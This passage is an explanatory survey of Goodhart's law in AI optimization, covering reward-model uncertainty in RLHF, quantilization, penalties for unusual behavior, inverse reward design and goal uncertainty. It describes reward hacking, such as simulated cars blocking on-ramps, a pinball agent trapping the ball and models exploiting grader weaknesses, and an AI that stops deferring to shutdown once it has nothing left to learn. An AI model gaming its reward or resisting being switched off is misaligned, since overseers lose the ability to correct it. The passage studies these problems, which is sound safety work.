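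Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three ways of combining scores are versions of one formula. They replace each single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards r, which can come from an ensemble or from a Bayesian reward model, and use the cautious score

−β ln E[e^(−r/β)].

Here β controls how cautious the estimate is, and it is unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curves. A very large β gives the mean, and a β near zero gives the lowest possible reward. If the distribution is normal, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

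Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer 2 points and the other two give it −1. The mean is 1.4, but with β = 1 the cautious score is only 0.43. If all ten give it 2 points, the cautious score is 2, even if the answer is terrible. Hahami and colleagues say that the formula is only as informative as the distribution it uses. They report no experiments, and they note that a variance estimated from five models is typically off by about 71%.

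A variance penalty lowers every uncertain score, whereas Bayesian shrinkage lowers high scores and raises low ones. The penalty may prevent more reward hacking, but the resulting scores are no longer forecasts that are right on average.

A penalty based on how unusual an answer is, rather than on how much reward models disagree, can respond to errors the models share. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) proposes a penalty on rewards that come from features that rarely vary in the original model's answers. This could discourage an odd answer that every reward model overrates, but it would also discourage an unusual answer that is better.

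### KL penalties and fresh labels

KL penalties have the same drawback. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, with or without a penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It can prevent the later fall in the gold score, but it doesn't make the reward model more accurate, and too large a penalty gives up real improvements.

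Collecting new human labels as the language model changes should do more about shared error, because it teaches the reward model about the kinds of answers the language model now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their curve. If developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final score is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The new labels add βd ln k but leave the α term unchanged. On their interpretation, this would reduce extremal Goodhart but not regressional Goodhart. They didn't test it, and they assumed α and β stay the same in every round.

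### Held-out evaluation

Held-out evaluation can work very well if the check measures true value. Gui and colleagues used half of their prompts to find the best n for each reward model and the other half to test it. They limited n only where the top-scoring answers to the first half were worse than average. In the six failing combinations, this raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over best-of-32. A softer rule, which favors high-scoring answers without always taking the top one, did almost as well, and its gain also rounds to 9.2 points.

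The limit doesn't repair the reward model. Where best-of-n did harm from the start, the best policy was to take a random answer. The average gain over all 65 combinations was only 0.9 points, because most didn't need a limit. The test also can't show what would happen with more than 32 answers.

A second reward model is a weaker check. Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to pick answers and others to score them. Models with the same pretraining as the first scored the answers considerably higher than models with different pretraining did. Using PaLM 2, a separate language model, they also found declines that their main evaluator had missed, probably because that evaluator had learned from the same preference data.

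Splitting the data doesn't help if both halves lead to the same mistake. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which an analyst fits a straight line to the effects of a treatment and chooses the strongest treatment. The line predicts a large benefit, but the actual benefit is zero. The estimate looks accurate on past data, and the analyst uses separate samples to choose and to evaluate. The error goes undetected because the line is wrong in a region where both samples have little data.

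### When the model games its grading

A model could also aim its answers at a weakness in the grader, which would be adversarial Goodhart rather than random noise. Regrading such an answer the same way, or with a second grader that has the same weakness, would give the same wrong score. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their results to capture this, because their models weren't powerful enough to do it. They warned that their curves may not hold for models that are.

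## Why does shrinkage not remove extremal Goodhart?

Bayesian shrinkage discounts a score according to how closely scores and true values were correlated in past cases. This works if the winning option resembles those cases, but in extremal Goodhart it is too different from them for the correlation to hold. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, needed leg braces to walk. An estimate based on people of more usual heights would overrate him as a player, even after shrinkage.

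### Two ways for the relation to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant call one of their two models of extremal Goodhart *model insufficiency*. In it, people use a simplified formula that is nearly right for the cases they have seen, but the terms it leaves out grow large elsewhere.

Suppose s bags of fertilizer raise the profit on a field by s − 0.01s³, in hundreds of dollars. A farmer who has tried up to two bags fits a straight line, U = s, which is never off by more than about 4% in that range. For 20 bags the line predicts a gain of $2,000, but he would lose $6,000. The largest possible gain is $385, with 5.8 bags.

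Shrinkage would barely change his forecast. The line fits his past fields so well that he would estimate a tiny error variance, which puts the shrinkage factor b close to 1. Better data for ordinary amounts would make him trust the line more for extreme amounts too.

The second model is a *change in regime*. Here the relation itself is different above some threshold a:

- V = U + x, if U is at most a
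- V = U + y, if U is greater than a.

Manheim and Garrabrant's examples involve wind. A gauge may read too low in winds stronger than those it was built for, so the damage at its highest readings differs from what we would predict from the lower ones. Wind speed also varies with height differently within the atmospheric boundary layer, the air nearest the ground, than above it.

The farmer could in principle discover the cubic term from very precise trials with one or two bags. But if the regime changes at a threshold, even perfect data from below it contain no information about y.

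### When the boundary decides

A proxy can also fail because the feasible options run out. In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant takes correlated, normally distributed U and V, and treats all points beyond a certain distance from the center as impossible. Someone then samples from the remaining points and keeps the one with the highest U.

Suppose U and V have a correlation of 0.8, each has a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff is a circle of radius 5. At first, sampling more points raises V along with U. The average V peaks at about 2.7, when U is about 3.7, which is roughly the highest U in a sample of 20,000 points. Beyond that, the circle limits V to lower and lower values. Finding a U of 4.5 takes more than 100 million points, and V then averages only about 2.0. At the highest possible U, which is 5, V is 0, whereas a straight line fitted to ordinary points would predict a V of 4.

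Without the circle, V would keep rising with U however many points the chooser sampled. Garrabrant uses this to distinguish extremal from regressional Goodhart, since only the extremal type disappears in the uncut normal distribution.

The chooser in this example has wasted a very long search, but she does no worse than if she had picked a point at random, because 0 is the average value of V.

### One option in a million

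She can do far worse if the extreme options are bad and not just mediocre. Suppose that for ordinary options, V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One option in a million instead has a score of 20 and a true value of −100.

The chooser first checks 10,000 options, measuring both U and V. She has a 99% chance of finding none of the rare ones. In that case, V is half of U on average in her data, so she correctly concludes that she should halve every estimate. She then searches for the option with the highest score, and the result depends on how many options she searches.

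| Options searched | Chance that the top one is rare | Average forecast after shrinkage | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 1.77 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.19 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 2.80 | 1.70 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3.8 | −6.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 7.6 | −62 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 10 | −100 |

The top-scoring option is almost always fine when she chooses from 10,000, but when she chooses from ten million it is almost certainly one of the rare options that she forecasts at +10 and that are really worth −100. Halving every score doesn't change the ranking, so the rare option still ranks first. Its forecast after halving is +10, while the best ordinary option's score of about 7.5 becomes a forecast of 3.75.

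More data might not help her either. She would need to check about three million options to have a 95% chance of finding even one rare one. If she checked every option and fitted a straight line, its slope would be 0.499, compared with 0.5 without the rare options, and the correlation between U and V would be 0.702 instead of 0.707. The rare options are too few to change either figure much, but she would still find them if she searched long enough.

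A prior that includes the rare class does solve the problem. The probability that an ordinary option scores 20 or more is only about 10^−45. So even if she had thought that just one option in a trillion belonged to the rare class, she would be practically certain that an option scoring 20 did. She would forecast its value as −100, reject it, and take the best ordinary option, worth about 3.75.

She can reject the rare options without knowing that they are terrible. If she believed that such a high score was unrelated to an option's value, she would expect the option to be worth the average, 0, and would still reject it. But if she thought that nine in ten of these options were breakthroughs worth 20 and one in ten was worth −100, she would expect 8 on average and choose one.

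*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, accepts that a Bayesian solution works in principle if the prior reflects the possible risks well enough, but doubts that anyone could trust a prior that far. The search selects the top proposals because they look good under that same prior. If the chooser adds one class of bad options to her prior but overlooks another that scores 30, a longer search will find the overlooked class. It is even harder to say whether anyone could write a broad enough prior over human goals.

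### How this differs from noise

Averaging many fresh assessments would remove noise, but in this example the analysts would report 20 every time.

Her estimate of b is correct for the options it came from, but she applies it to different options. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the same shift in language models, where high rewards correlate with real quality early in training, but strong optimization moves the model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

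Independent errors can lead a chooser to expect too much, but they can't make selection worse than picking at random. Here, though, the option she selects is worth −100, while a random option is worth about 0. An accurate forecast would help only if she saw it before choosing.

### Goodhart effects without any noise

In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) studied agents that maximize a fixed but slightly wrong reward. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, where they could calculate the true reward exactly. In each world they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended them in different proportions to make ten proxies. They then optimized each proxy with increasing pressure.

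In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell from an earlier peak. The proxies were random blends, so this doesn't indicate how often a carefully designed proxy would fail. But the experiments show that this drop can occur without noise or an adversary.

They explain this geometrically, describing a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function corresponds to a direction in which reward increases. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both. Once the policy reaches a face, it can only move along that face, and doing so in the direction that raises the proxy may lower the true reward.

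For example, suppose an agent has a six-hour shift to divide between two jobs, A and B. The true reward is 1 for each hour of A and 2 for each hour of B, but the proxy swaps these values. The angle between the two reward vectors is about 37°. Starting from zero hours of each job, the agent raises the proxy fastest by adding two hours of A for each hour of B. When the shift is full, it is doing four hours of A and two of B, with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of 8. It can now raise the proxy only by moving time from B to A, so it ends with six hours of A, a proxy reward of 12 and a true reward of 6.

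As in Garrabrant's circle, the limit on what is possible makes a useful proxy harmful. Karwowski and colleagues also show why more optimization pressure makes this more likely. As the pressure increases, the agent keeps hitting new faces of the feasible region and has to change direction, and after each change the true reward may start to fall.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies more realistic tasks. It counts a reward as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward under a *base policy*, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. It defines reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that gets less true reward than the base policy does.

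In one traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars try to improve the flow among human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But the optimized cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp for long, so ordinary traffic offers almost no evidence about how blocking a ramp affects commutes.

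A high correlation between score and true value under ordinary behavior gives little protection against extremal Goodhart. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a prompt. Two are common. One has a true value of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, and the other has a true value of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. The third appears 2% of the time and has a true value of 0.4 and a score of 0.64. Over the model's ordinary answers, the correlation between score and value is 0.88, yet the answer with the highest score is the worst of the three.

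### Penalties for unusual behavior

If the estimates can't be corrected, the chooser can search less hard. Karwowski and colleagues propose stopping early. A developer who knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ stops when the proxy's gain per unit of policy movement falls below sin θ times its initial rate. In the example of the two jobs, θ is 37°, so the threshold is 60% of the initial rate. The rate drops to 32% when the shift is full, so the rule stops the agent at the right point.

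The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it also gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this reward because it has to protect against all the true rewards within the angle θ, and most of them would have kept rising. If the true reward were 3 for an hour of A and 2 for an hour of B, stopping at four hours of A and two of B would earn 16, while going on would earn 18. If the developer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds.

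Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty for straying from the base policy. They prove that, if r is the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy,

gain in V ≥ (1/r) · (gain in U − √((1 − r²) · χ²)),

where both gains are in standard deviations. The χ² divergence is the ratio of each choice's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's choices, minus 1. It reacts much more strongly to rare choices than the KL divergence does. A policy that always picked the one-in-a-million option would have a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats, but its χ² divergence would be about a million. The formula would then warn of a possible loss of about 1,000 standard deviations. The real loss is about 100.

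They tested several such penalties. The table shows the true reward in each environment, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy without a penalty | Proxy with the best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
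| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tried |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimizing the proxy without a penalty was much worse than keeping the existing policy, while optimizing it with the right penalty was better in every environment. In the pandemic simulator, however, the improvement was only about a fifth of that from training on the true reward. These results also use the best strength of each penalty, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by measuring the true reward, and a developer who could do that routinely would have less need for a proxy.

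Penalizing unusual combinations of glucose level and action worked, but penalizing unusual actions did no better than the base policy. This is because the insulin policy could give only slightly less insulin than the base policy in each decision and still drive patients' glucose far outside the healthy range over time.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead train the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. Their policies had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. But the correlation does not constrain the true reward in situations the base policy never reaches, so the worst case there is arbitrarily bad. Their guarantee, like the formula above, covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy sometimes reaches.

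### Quantilization

In 2015, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed another way to limit the search, called a *quantilizer*. It starts with a distribution of options that people trust, such as the actions a human might take, ranks them by U, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

Picking at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of a random draw from the whole distribution. According to MIRI's summary of Taylor's paper, picking from the top 10% leads to at most 10 times as much expected harm as relying on the trusted distribution, and picking from the top 1% leads to at most 100 times as much. The chooser doesn't need to know which options are harmful or why.

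In the one-in-a-million example, the rare class costs 0.0001 on average if she picks at random. The following table shows what happens if she quantilizes:

| Picks at random from | Chance of a rare option | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.01% | 1.87 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.28 |
| Top 0.01% | 1% | 1.77 |
| Top 0.001% | 10% | −7 |
| Top one in a million | 100% | −100 |

She gets her best average, about 2.3, when q is roughly one in 2,000. That setting is safe however many options she has, but its average is well below the 3.75 she could get from ten million options if she knew about the rare class. To find the best q, she would also have to know how common the rare options are. *Embedded Agency* warns that lowering q will seem to improve results until it fails, possibly suddenly. Going from the top 0.1% to the top 0.01% improves 99% of her picks, so after a few trials of each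 she would probably choose the top 0.01%, which is worse on average.

The guarantee also requires a trustworthy distribution. A commenter on *when to use quantilization* asks whether the idea amounts to pass/fail grading for teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. The post's author replies that it is like hiring at random from the teachers above some threshold, and admits that this may fail if all the teachers exploit the tests as much as they can.

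An AI developer would probably have to learn the trusted distribution from examples of human behavior. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a KL penalty toward a learned prediction of a trusted policy does not reliably control an advanced agent, though a penalty toward the trusted policy itself might. A predictor has to leave some probability on actions that the people it learned from would never take.

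Carey (2019) shows in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee holds if there is a limit on how far the proxy can *understate* an option's value. Without that limit, large hidden benefits can cancel large hidden harms in the trusted distribution. Suppose half of ordinary actions have side effects worth +1,000 and the other half −1,000. Human behavior is then harmless on average, but the top 1% of actions by score might all be harmful. Carey shows that in such cases only imitating the whole distribution has a guarantee.

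He also tried quantilization in three simulated tasks. In one, a pinball game, an optimizer can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which he treated as something the designer didn't want. Quantilizers did better than optimizers in all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, one quantilizer was substantially better at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task for which the theory gave a guarantee.

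Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee. A chooser who picks from the top eighth in each of two decisions can make a particular pair of actions 64 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, and over ten decisions, the factor is about a billion. If she quantilizes over whole plans instead, the factor stays at eight, but she has to rank complete plans. *Embedded Agency* says that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds other agents. But MIRI's summary suggests that the agent may avoid handing decisions to a maximizer if doing so is unusual under the trusted distribution.

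### When people can test the extreme options

A chooser who can find out what the top options are worth may not need to limit the search. The farmer can put 20 bags on one corner of a field. He loses that corner's crop, but he gets data from the extreme end of the range and can fit a better curve. The remaining error is ordinary error between points he has observed, and shrinkage can deal with that.

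Testing also works in the one-in-a-million example. Among ten million options, about ten are rare, and these have the highest scores. If she tests options from the highest score down, she will reject about ten before reaching an ordinary one worth about 3.75.

But she has to be willing to believe the test. Her model of ordinary options implies that an option with a score of 20 is worth 10, give or take 0.7. Suppose the test has an error with a standard deviation of 10, and the result is −100. If she applied the shrinkage formula again, she would treat the result as a fluke and lower her forecast only from 10 to 9.45. A sensible person would notice that the result is 11 standard deviations below the forecast and conclude that the model is wrong, but a chooser who only updates within the model will never reach that conclusion.

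Larger searches also require more testing. In a search of ten billion options, she would have to reject about 10,000 before she reached an ordinary one, and it would be worth only about 0.8 more than the best of ten million. That may be acceptable if each test takes little effort, as with headlines on a website. For checks that take more effort, Karwowski and colleagues suggest using them more sparingly. The agent would start with a rough proxy and ask for better information about the true reward only when the remaining uncertainty affects what it should do next. They explored this idea only briefly.

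This depends on tests that are harmless and realistic. Traffic engineers could catch the blocked on-ramps in a simulator, or on one road in an afternoon. But if a plan's bad effects appear only when every road adopts it, they would learn much less from a small trial, and a full trial would do the damage they wanted to avoid.

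## Can an AI avoid the problem by treating its goal as uncertain?

Designers could make an AI uncertain about its goal, instead of giving it a fixed goal and limiting how hard it searches. The AI would treat the written goal as evidence about what its designers want, and would consider other things they might have meant. If a strange plan scored extremely well on the written goal, the AI could suspect that its designers hadn't considered that plan when they wrote the goal.

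In principle, treating the goal as uncertain works against every type of Goodhart effect. The earlier proof that a Bayesian chooser has no expected disappointment doesn't depend on where the errors come from. If an AI has correct beliefs about how its proxy relates to V, those beliefs account for the chance that extreme options are bad or that other agents have rigged options to look good. *AISC team report* concludes that an AI with ideal beliefs should choose the option with the highest expected value. It could still be unlucky, but nobody with the same information could do better on average.

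### A robot that generalizes from its instructions

Stuart Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, proposes a way to get closer to such beliefs. He argues that an AI, unlike an employee, has no private interests for its goal to keep in check. Its designers can therefore give it their best guess about V together with everything they know about how that guess might be wrong. A company, by contrast, may tie its managers' pay to the share price because it can't easily measure how well they serve its real aims, and a more complicated goal would only give them more ways to cheat.

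Armstrong's example is a robot that must cross a grid to reach a flag and loses points for every turn it takes. If its designers penalize it for running over a baby, it avoids the baby but crushes some vases, which they also value. They could add a penalty for vases, but the robot would then crush anything else they forgot to penalize. Armstrong wants the robot to treat the baby as one example of the things it shouldn't crush. From a set of labeled examples, it might learn that people value about one object in six, and value each of those a tenth as much as a baby.

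Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each turn and 200 for running over a baby. It then loses 20 points for crushing an object that people value, and an average of 20/6, or about 3.3 points, for crushing an unknown object. The robot will take a two-turn detour to spare an unknown object, but not a four-turn one.

People may also be overconfident about their own instructions. In Armstrong's story, they first tell the robot that one object in twelve matters, correct this to one in nine after it crushes too much, and then settle on one in six. With hindsight, they would have said one in three. The robot notices that every correction went in the same direction and moves to one in three by itself. It will now go six turns out of its way to spare an unknown object.

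The robot can learn this because its model already contains a number for the share of objects that matter. In the comments, Wei Dai asked how the AI would discover the designers' mistake if they were certain that some kind of computation was neither good nor bad, when it was actually terrible. Armstrong replied that this part of the proposal was still an aspiration.

### When it is right to bet everything on one goal

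An agent that is uncertain about its goal doesn't always hedge. Armstrong describes a robot on a row of three squares. Under one possible goal, it earns a point for each turn on the left square, and under the other, a point for each turn on the right. The robot thinks the left goal is 50.1% likely to be correct. Its best policy is to go left and stay there, which earns an expected 0.501 points per turn. If it walked back and forth to serve both goals, it would spend half its time on the empty middle square and earn only 0.25.

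Armstrong points out that someone who cared only about the right square would have agreed to back the likelier goal if they didn't yet know which one that would be. The robot's behavior still looks like a typical Goodhart failure, because a tiny difference in probability makes it ignore one goal completely. Armstrong concludes that when such behavior seems frightening, it's because people know something about their values that the example leaves out.

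Often they know that losing one valued thing entirely would be very bad. Armstrong's example is that a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is not as good as one with both. Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort to divide between them, and thinks there is a 60% chance that only friendship matters and a 40% chance that only fun does. If value is proportional to effort, it should put all 100 units into friendship. If value rises with the logarithm of effort, it should maximize

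0.6 ln(friendship) + 0.4 ln(fun),

and the best split is 60 units and 40. Each possible value gets a share of the effort equal to its probability.

Armstrong lists other facts that designers might leave out. The true goal may be more complicated than the other possible goals, in which case a preference for simple hypotheses gives it too little probability. It may also be harder to satisfy, in which case the AI puts its effort into easier goals. Finally, pursuing one possible goal may help or hinder another. If the robot could reach a square worth 0.7 points under the left goal and 0.5 under the right goal, it would go there and serve both. It would also go to a square worth 1.5 under the left goal and −0.1 under the right goal, at the expense of the right goal.

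### Penalizing uncertainty and investigating first

Roger Dearnaley, an AI engineer, thinks statisticians solved this form of Goodhart's law decades ago, and he doesn't understand why alignment researchers still treat it as an obstacle. He would have the AI estimate how much *Knightian uncertainty* affects each option, meaning uncertainty about which model of the world is right rather than chance within a known model. The AI would then subtract several standard deviations of this uncertainty from the option's estimated value. He suggests five as a rule of thumb, which is about the average size of the largest of two million normally distributed errors.

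Suppose a familiar option has an estimated value of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new one has an estimated value of 20 with a standard deviation of 10. After a penalty of five standard deviations, they score 4.5 and −30, so the AI keeps to the familiar option. But the new option might be very good, so Dearnaley's AI also looks for a safe way to find out. If a small trial changes the estimate to 18 with a standard deviation of 1, the new option scores 13 and the AI adopts it. The penalty shrinks as the AI learns, which is an advantage over a fixed penalty for unusual behavior.

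Dearnaley's *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* adds that an AI would need these abilities to do science. A scientist has to compare rival hypotheses and recognize when a model is being used outside the range where it works. An AI that made Goodhart's law mistakes whenever it faced unfamiliar situations would be a poor scientist, and therefore less dangerous. A *value learner*, an AI that tries to learn what people want and act on it, would also have a reason to study human preferences, because it couldn't safely take actions with unfamiliar results until it understood those preferences better.

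Calling this problem solved is too strong. Dearnaley cites Smith and Winkler and a 1961 article by James and Stein, but both works deal with noise whose size a statistician knows or can measure. Subtracting five standard deviations also requires knowing the standard deviation, which is about as hard to estimate as the plan's value when the plan is unlike anything in the data.

### Inverse reward design

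*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for deciding where an AI should be uncertain about its goal. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. If the robot later encounters lava, which her reward function doesn't cover, it may drive in if it optimizes the reward function as written.

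They treat Alice's reward function as an observation about what she wants. They assume she is more likely to write a given reward function if it produces behavior she would like *on the maps she had in mind*. The probability that she writes it, given her true goal, is proportional to

e^(βR),

where R is how well the resulting behavior serves her true goal on those maps. Here β stands for her skill at writing reward functions. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to work backward from what she wrote to what she might want.

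Her maps had no lava, so R is the same for any two possible goals that differ only about lava. Her reward function is therefore no evidence about which of them she holds, even if it gives lava a value of zero. The robot becomes fairly sure about dirt and grass but stays as unsure about lava as it was at the start.

To use this uncertainty, the robot judges each route by the worst of the goals it still considers plausible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it on maps that were 5% lava. On simple maps, it reliably avoided the lava. It also avoided lava when it had only 50 raw sensor readings and no lava detector. It did worse when Alice defined the reward through a classifier that labeled every square as dirt, grass or target. Those labels aren't a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings, so the robot had to find a weighted sum that matched the behavior she wanted and also work out how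 unsure to be about it. In another test, one sensor registered lava as a target and another registered it as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors registered as one.

The robot had to plan for the worst case to avoid the lava. Suppose lava could be worth +10 or −10 with equal probability. Its average value is 0, so a robot that maximizes expected reward will cross it whenever that saves time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that maximizing the average over many reward functions is the same as maximizing their mean, which is a single reward function. The Bayesian part of the method identified where the robot was uncertain about the reward, but the robot avoided lava because it was also risk-averse.

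### Is the truth among the hypotheses?

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Abram Demski replies to Armstrong and raises the same point as a general objection. If optimizing a slightly wrong utility function (a rule that scores outcomes) is dangerous, why would optimizing an average of many slightly wrong ones be safe?

One answer is that optimizing a slightly wrong function is safe if the error is small for every option. Suppose the AI's function U never differs from the true value V by more than ε. The AI chooses the option with the highest U, so that option's U is at least the U of the option with the highest V. Each option's U can be off by at most ε, so the chosen option's V is at most 2ε below the best possible V. Averaging over many hypotheses helps if it reduces the largest error among the options the AI can reach. But evidence about familiar options may do little to limit the errors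 on unfamiliar ones.

Demski withdrew his claim about regressional Goodhart because the argument behind it treats the prior as objectively correct. Bayesians often make the weaker assumption of *realizability*, that at least one of their hypotheses is true. Demski doubts even this, because an AI is a small part of the world and can't hold a complete model of it.

An AI can become nearly certain of a false hypothesis if the true one is not among those it considers. Suppose it considers only two hypotheses about a fair coin, that it lands heads two-thirds of the time or one-third of the time, and starts out thinking them equally likely. Each head doubles the odds in favor of the first hypothesis, and each tail halves them. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by 100 or so, which makes the odds about 2^100, or 10^30, to one in favor of one of the hypotheses.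 The AI is then practically certain of a false hypothesis, and with more flips it may become just as certain of the other one.

The AI could find the mistake by simply keeping records, because heads come up half the time when it forecasts two-thirds. A forecaster that learns to correct such errors is *calibrated*. Demski points out that Bayesian learning doesn't guarantee calibration unless one of the hypotheses is true. He gives an example in which options estimated above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower those estimates and might choose an option estimated at 0.989 instead. Demski thinks calibration deals with much of regressional Goodhart. Extremal Goodhart remains, because an AI has few or no past results for the most extreme options.

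Even if one of the AI's hypotheses about human values is true, the others can outweigh it. Suppose an AI has 100 equally likely hypotheses, each of which scores plans from 0 to 1. A familiar plan scores 0.8 under all of them. A strange plan scores 1 under 90 of them and 0 under the other ten, for an average of 0.9. The AI chooses the strange plan, and if one of the ten is true, people lose everything. Demski expects a strong search to find plans like this, because there are many more unfamiliar plans than familiar ones and their scores vary more between hypotheses. A true hypothesis with a probability below one half is not guaranteed any influence on the choice.

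Armstrong replied that this worst case assumes value rises roughly in proportion to resources. If the AI knows that losing a key value is a disaster, low scores from ten of the 100 hypotheses should be enough to stop it. Demski mentioned a rule with a similar effect. It raises each hypothesis's score to the power of that hypothesis's probability and multiplies the results, so a single zero makes the product zero. The table compares three rules. Its last column adds a plan that people would hate but that all 100 hypotheses wrongly rate as good.

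| How the AI combines the hypotheses | Familiar plan | Strange plan, ten hypotheses object | Strange plan, all wrongly approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Average, with each objection counted as −10 | 0.8 | −0.1 | 1 |
| Worst score | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

Armstrong's answer works for the middle column, but no way of combining the hypotheses helps with the last column. He agrees that his approach needs realizability, meaning that the correct goal must be among the hypotheses. He hopes to ensure this by having the designers define the AI's goal as the output of a specified process that starts from observations of people. He adds that they don't have to foresee every problem, as long as the process would recognize a problem when it arose. Demski still prefers methods that work when every hypothesis is false, partly because humans may not have an exact utility function for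 an AI to find.

A construction like Armstrong's guarantees that the AI can learn what the process produces, but not that the process produces what people value. Armstrong wrote in his original post that if designers account properly for all their uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". But he thought it quite possible that some human uncertainty would never fit into the AI's model.

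*AISC team report* calls the remaining difficulty a second-level Goodhart's law. The AI doesn't have ideal beliefs, so it can't calculate an option's expected value under them. Instead it maximizes an estimate based on the beliefs it has, and that estimate is another proxy. It could form beliefs about how wrong its beliefs are, but it would then be maximizing a third proxy. The team hopes that one round of Bayesian reasoning narrows the gap, but doubts that more rounds would help, because if an AI could improve its estimate by thinking about its own errors, it should have done so in the first round.

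### Is the AI uncertain where it is wrong?

On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that a wide search will find any large flaws in the prior or in the estimates of variance. An AI's uncertainty about an option is a proxy for how wrong its estimate is, so a search for high scores with low uncertainty will favor options where the AI underestimates its error.

A penalty for uncertainty can fail if the AI underestimates its own errors. In the earlier search of ten million options, suppose the rare class, one in a million, has ordinary true values but errors with a standard deviation of 100. The AI assumes a standard deviation of 1, which is correct for the other options. There is a 99% chance that one of the rare options gets the highest score, typically around 150. The AI shrinks this to 75 and calculates a standard deviation of about 0.7 for that estimate, so subtracting five standard deviations still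 leaves about 71. On average the option is worth almost nothing, while the best-looking ordinary option is worth about 3.75.

Yudkowsky's other argument would apply even if the AI's statistics were perfect. He separates three things that are easy to confuse:

- V is what humans really value.
- T is the formal target, meaning whatever the designers' definition tells the AI to learn about.
- U is the AI's current estimate of T.

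The total error then has two parts:

U − V = (U − T) + (T − V).

As the AI gathers evidence, U − T shrinks. But T − V comes from a mistake in the definition, so evidence about T won't reduce it.

In his example, designers define T in terms of human brains. A young AI knows little about brains, so it treats people's behavior as evidence and listens when they warn it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain completely and finds that, under the definition, the best action is to feed people heroin, because that is what brains want most. People shout at it to stop, but it already knows everything about T that it could learn from their shouting.

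Dearnaley's penalty would shrink in the same way. Suppose the heroin plan has an estimated value of 20 on the formal target. While the AI's standard deviation is 8, the plan scores 20 − 40 = −20 and the AI rejects it. Once the scan has reduced the standard deviation to 0.1, the plan scores 20 − 0.5 = 19.5. The plan is as bad as before, but the penalty is now too small to protect people from it.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly distinguishes estimation error from misspecification. It argues that general-purpose AI needs a limit on how hard it optimizes, because both make the goal a model learns differ from what its developer intended.

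This is also the main issue in a dispute between MIRI and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. Russell's group wants AIs to be uncertain about human preferences, so that they have a reason to let people switch them off. An attempt to switch an AI off is evidence that its plan is bad. MIRI objects that the reason disappears once the AI has nothing left to learn from people. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is meant to serve human preferences. It plans to cover the universe with paperclips in humans' favorite color and is unsure only about the color. It might ask people which color they like, but it would have no reason to ask whether they want paperclips.

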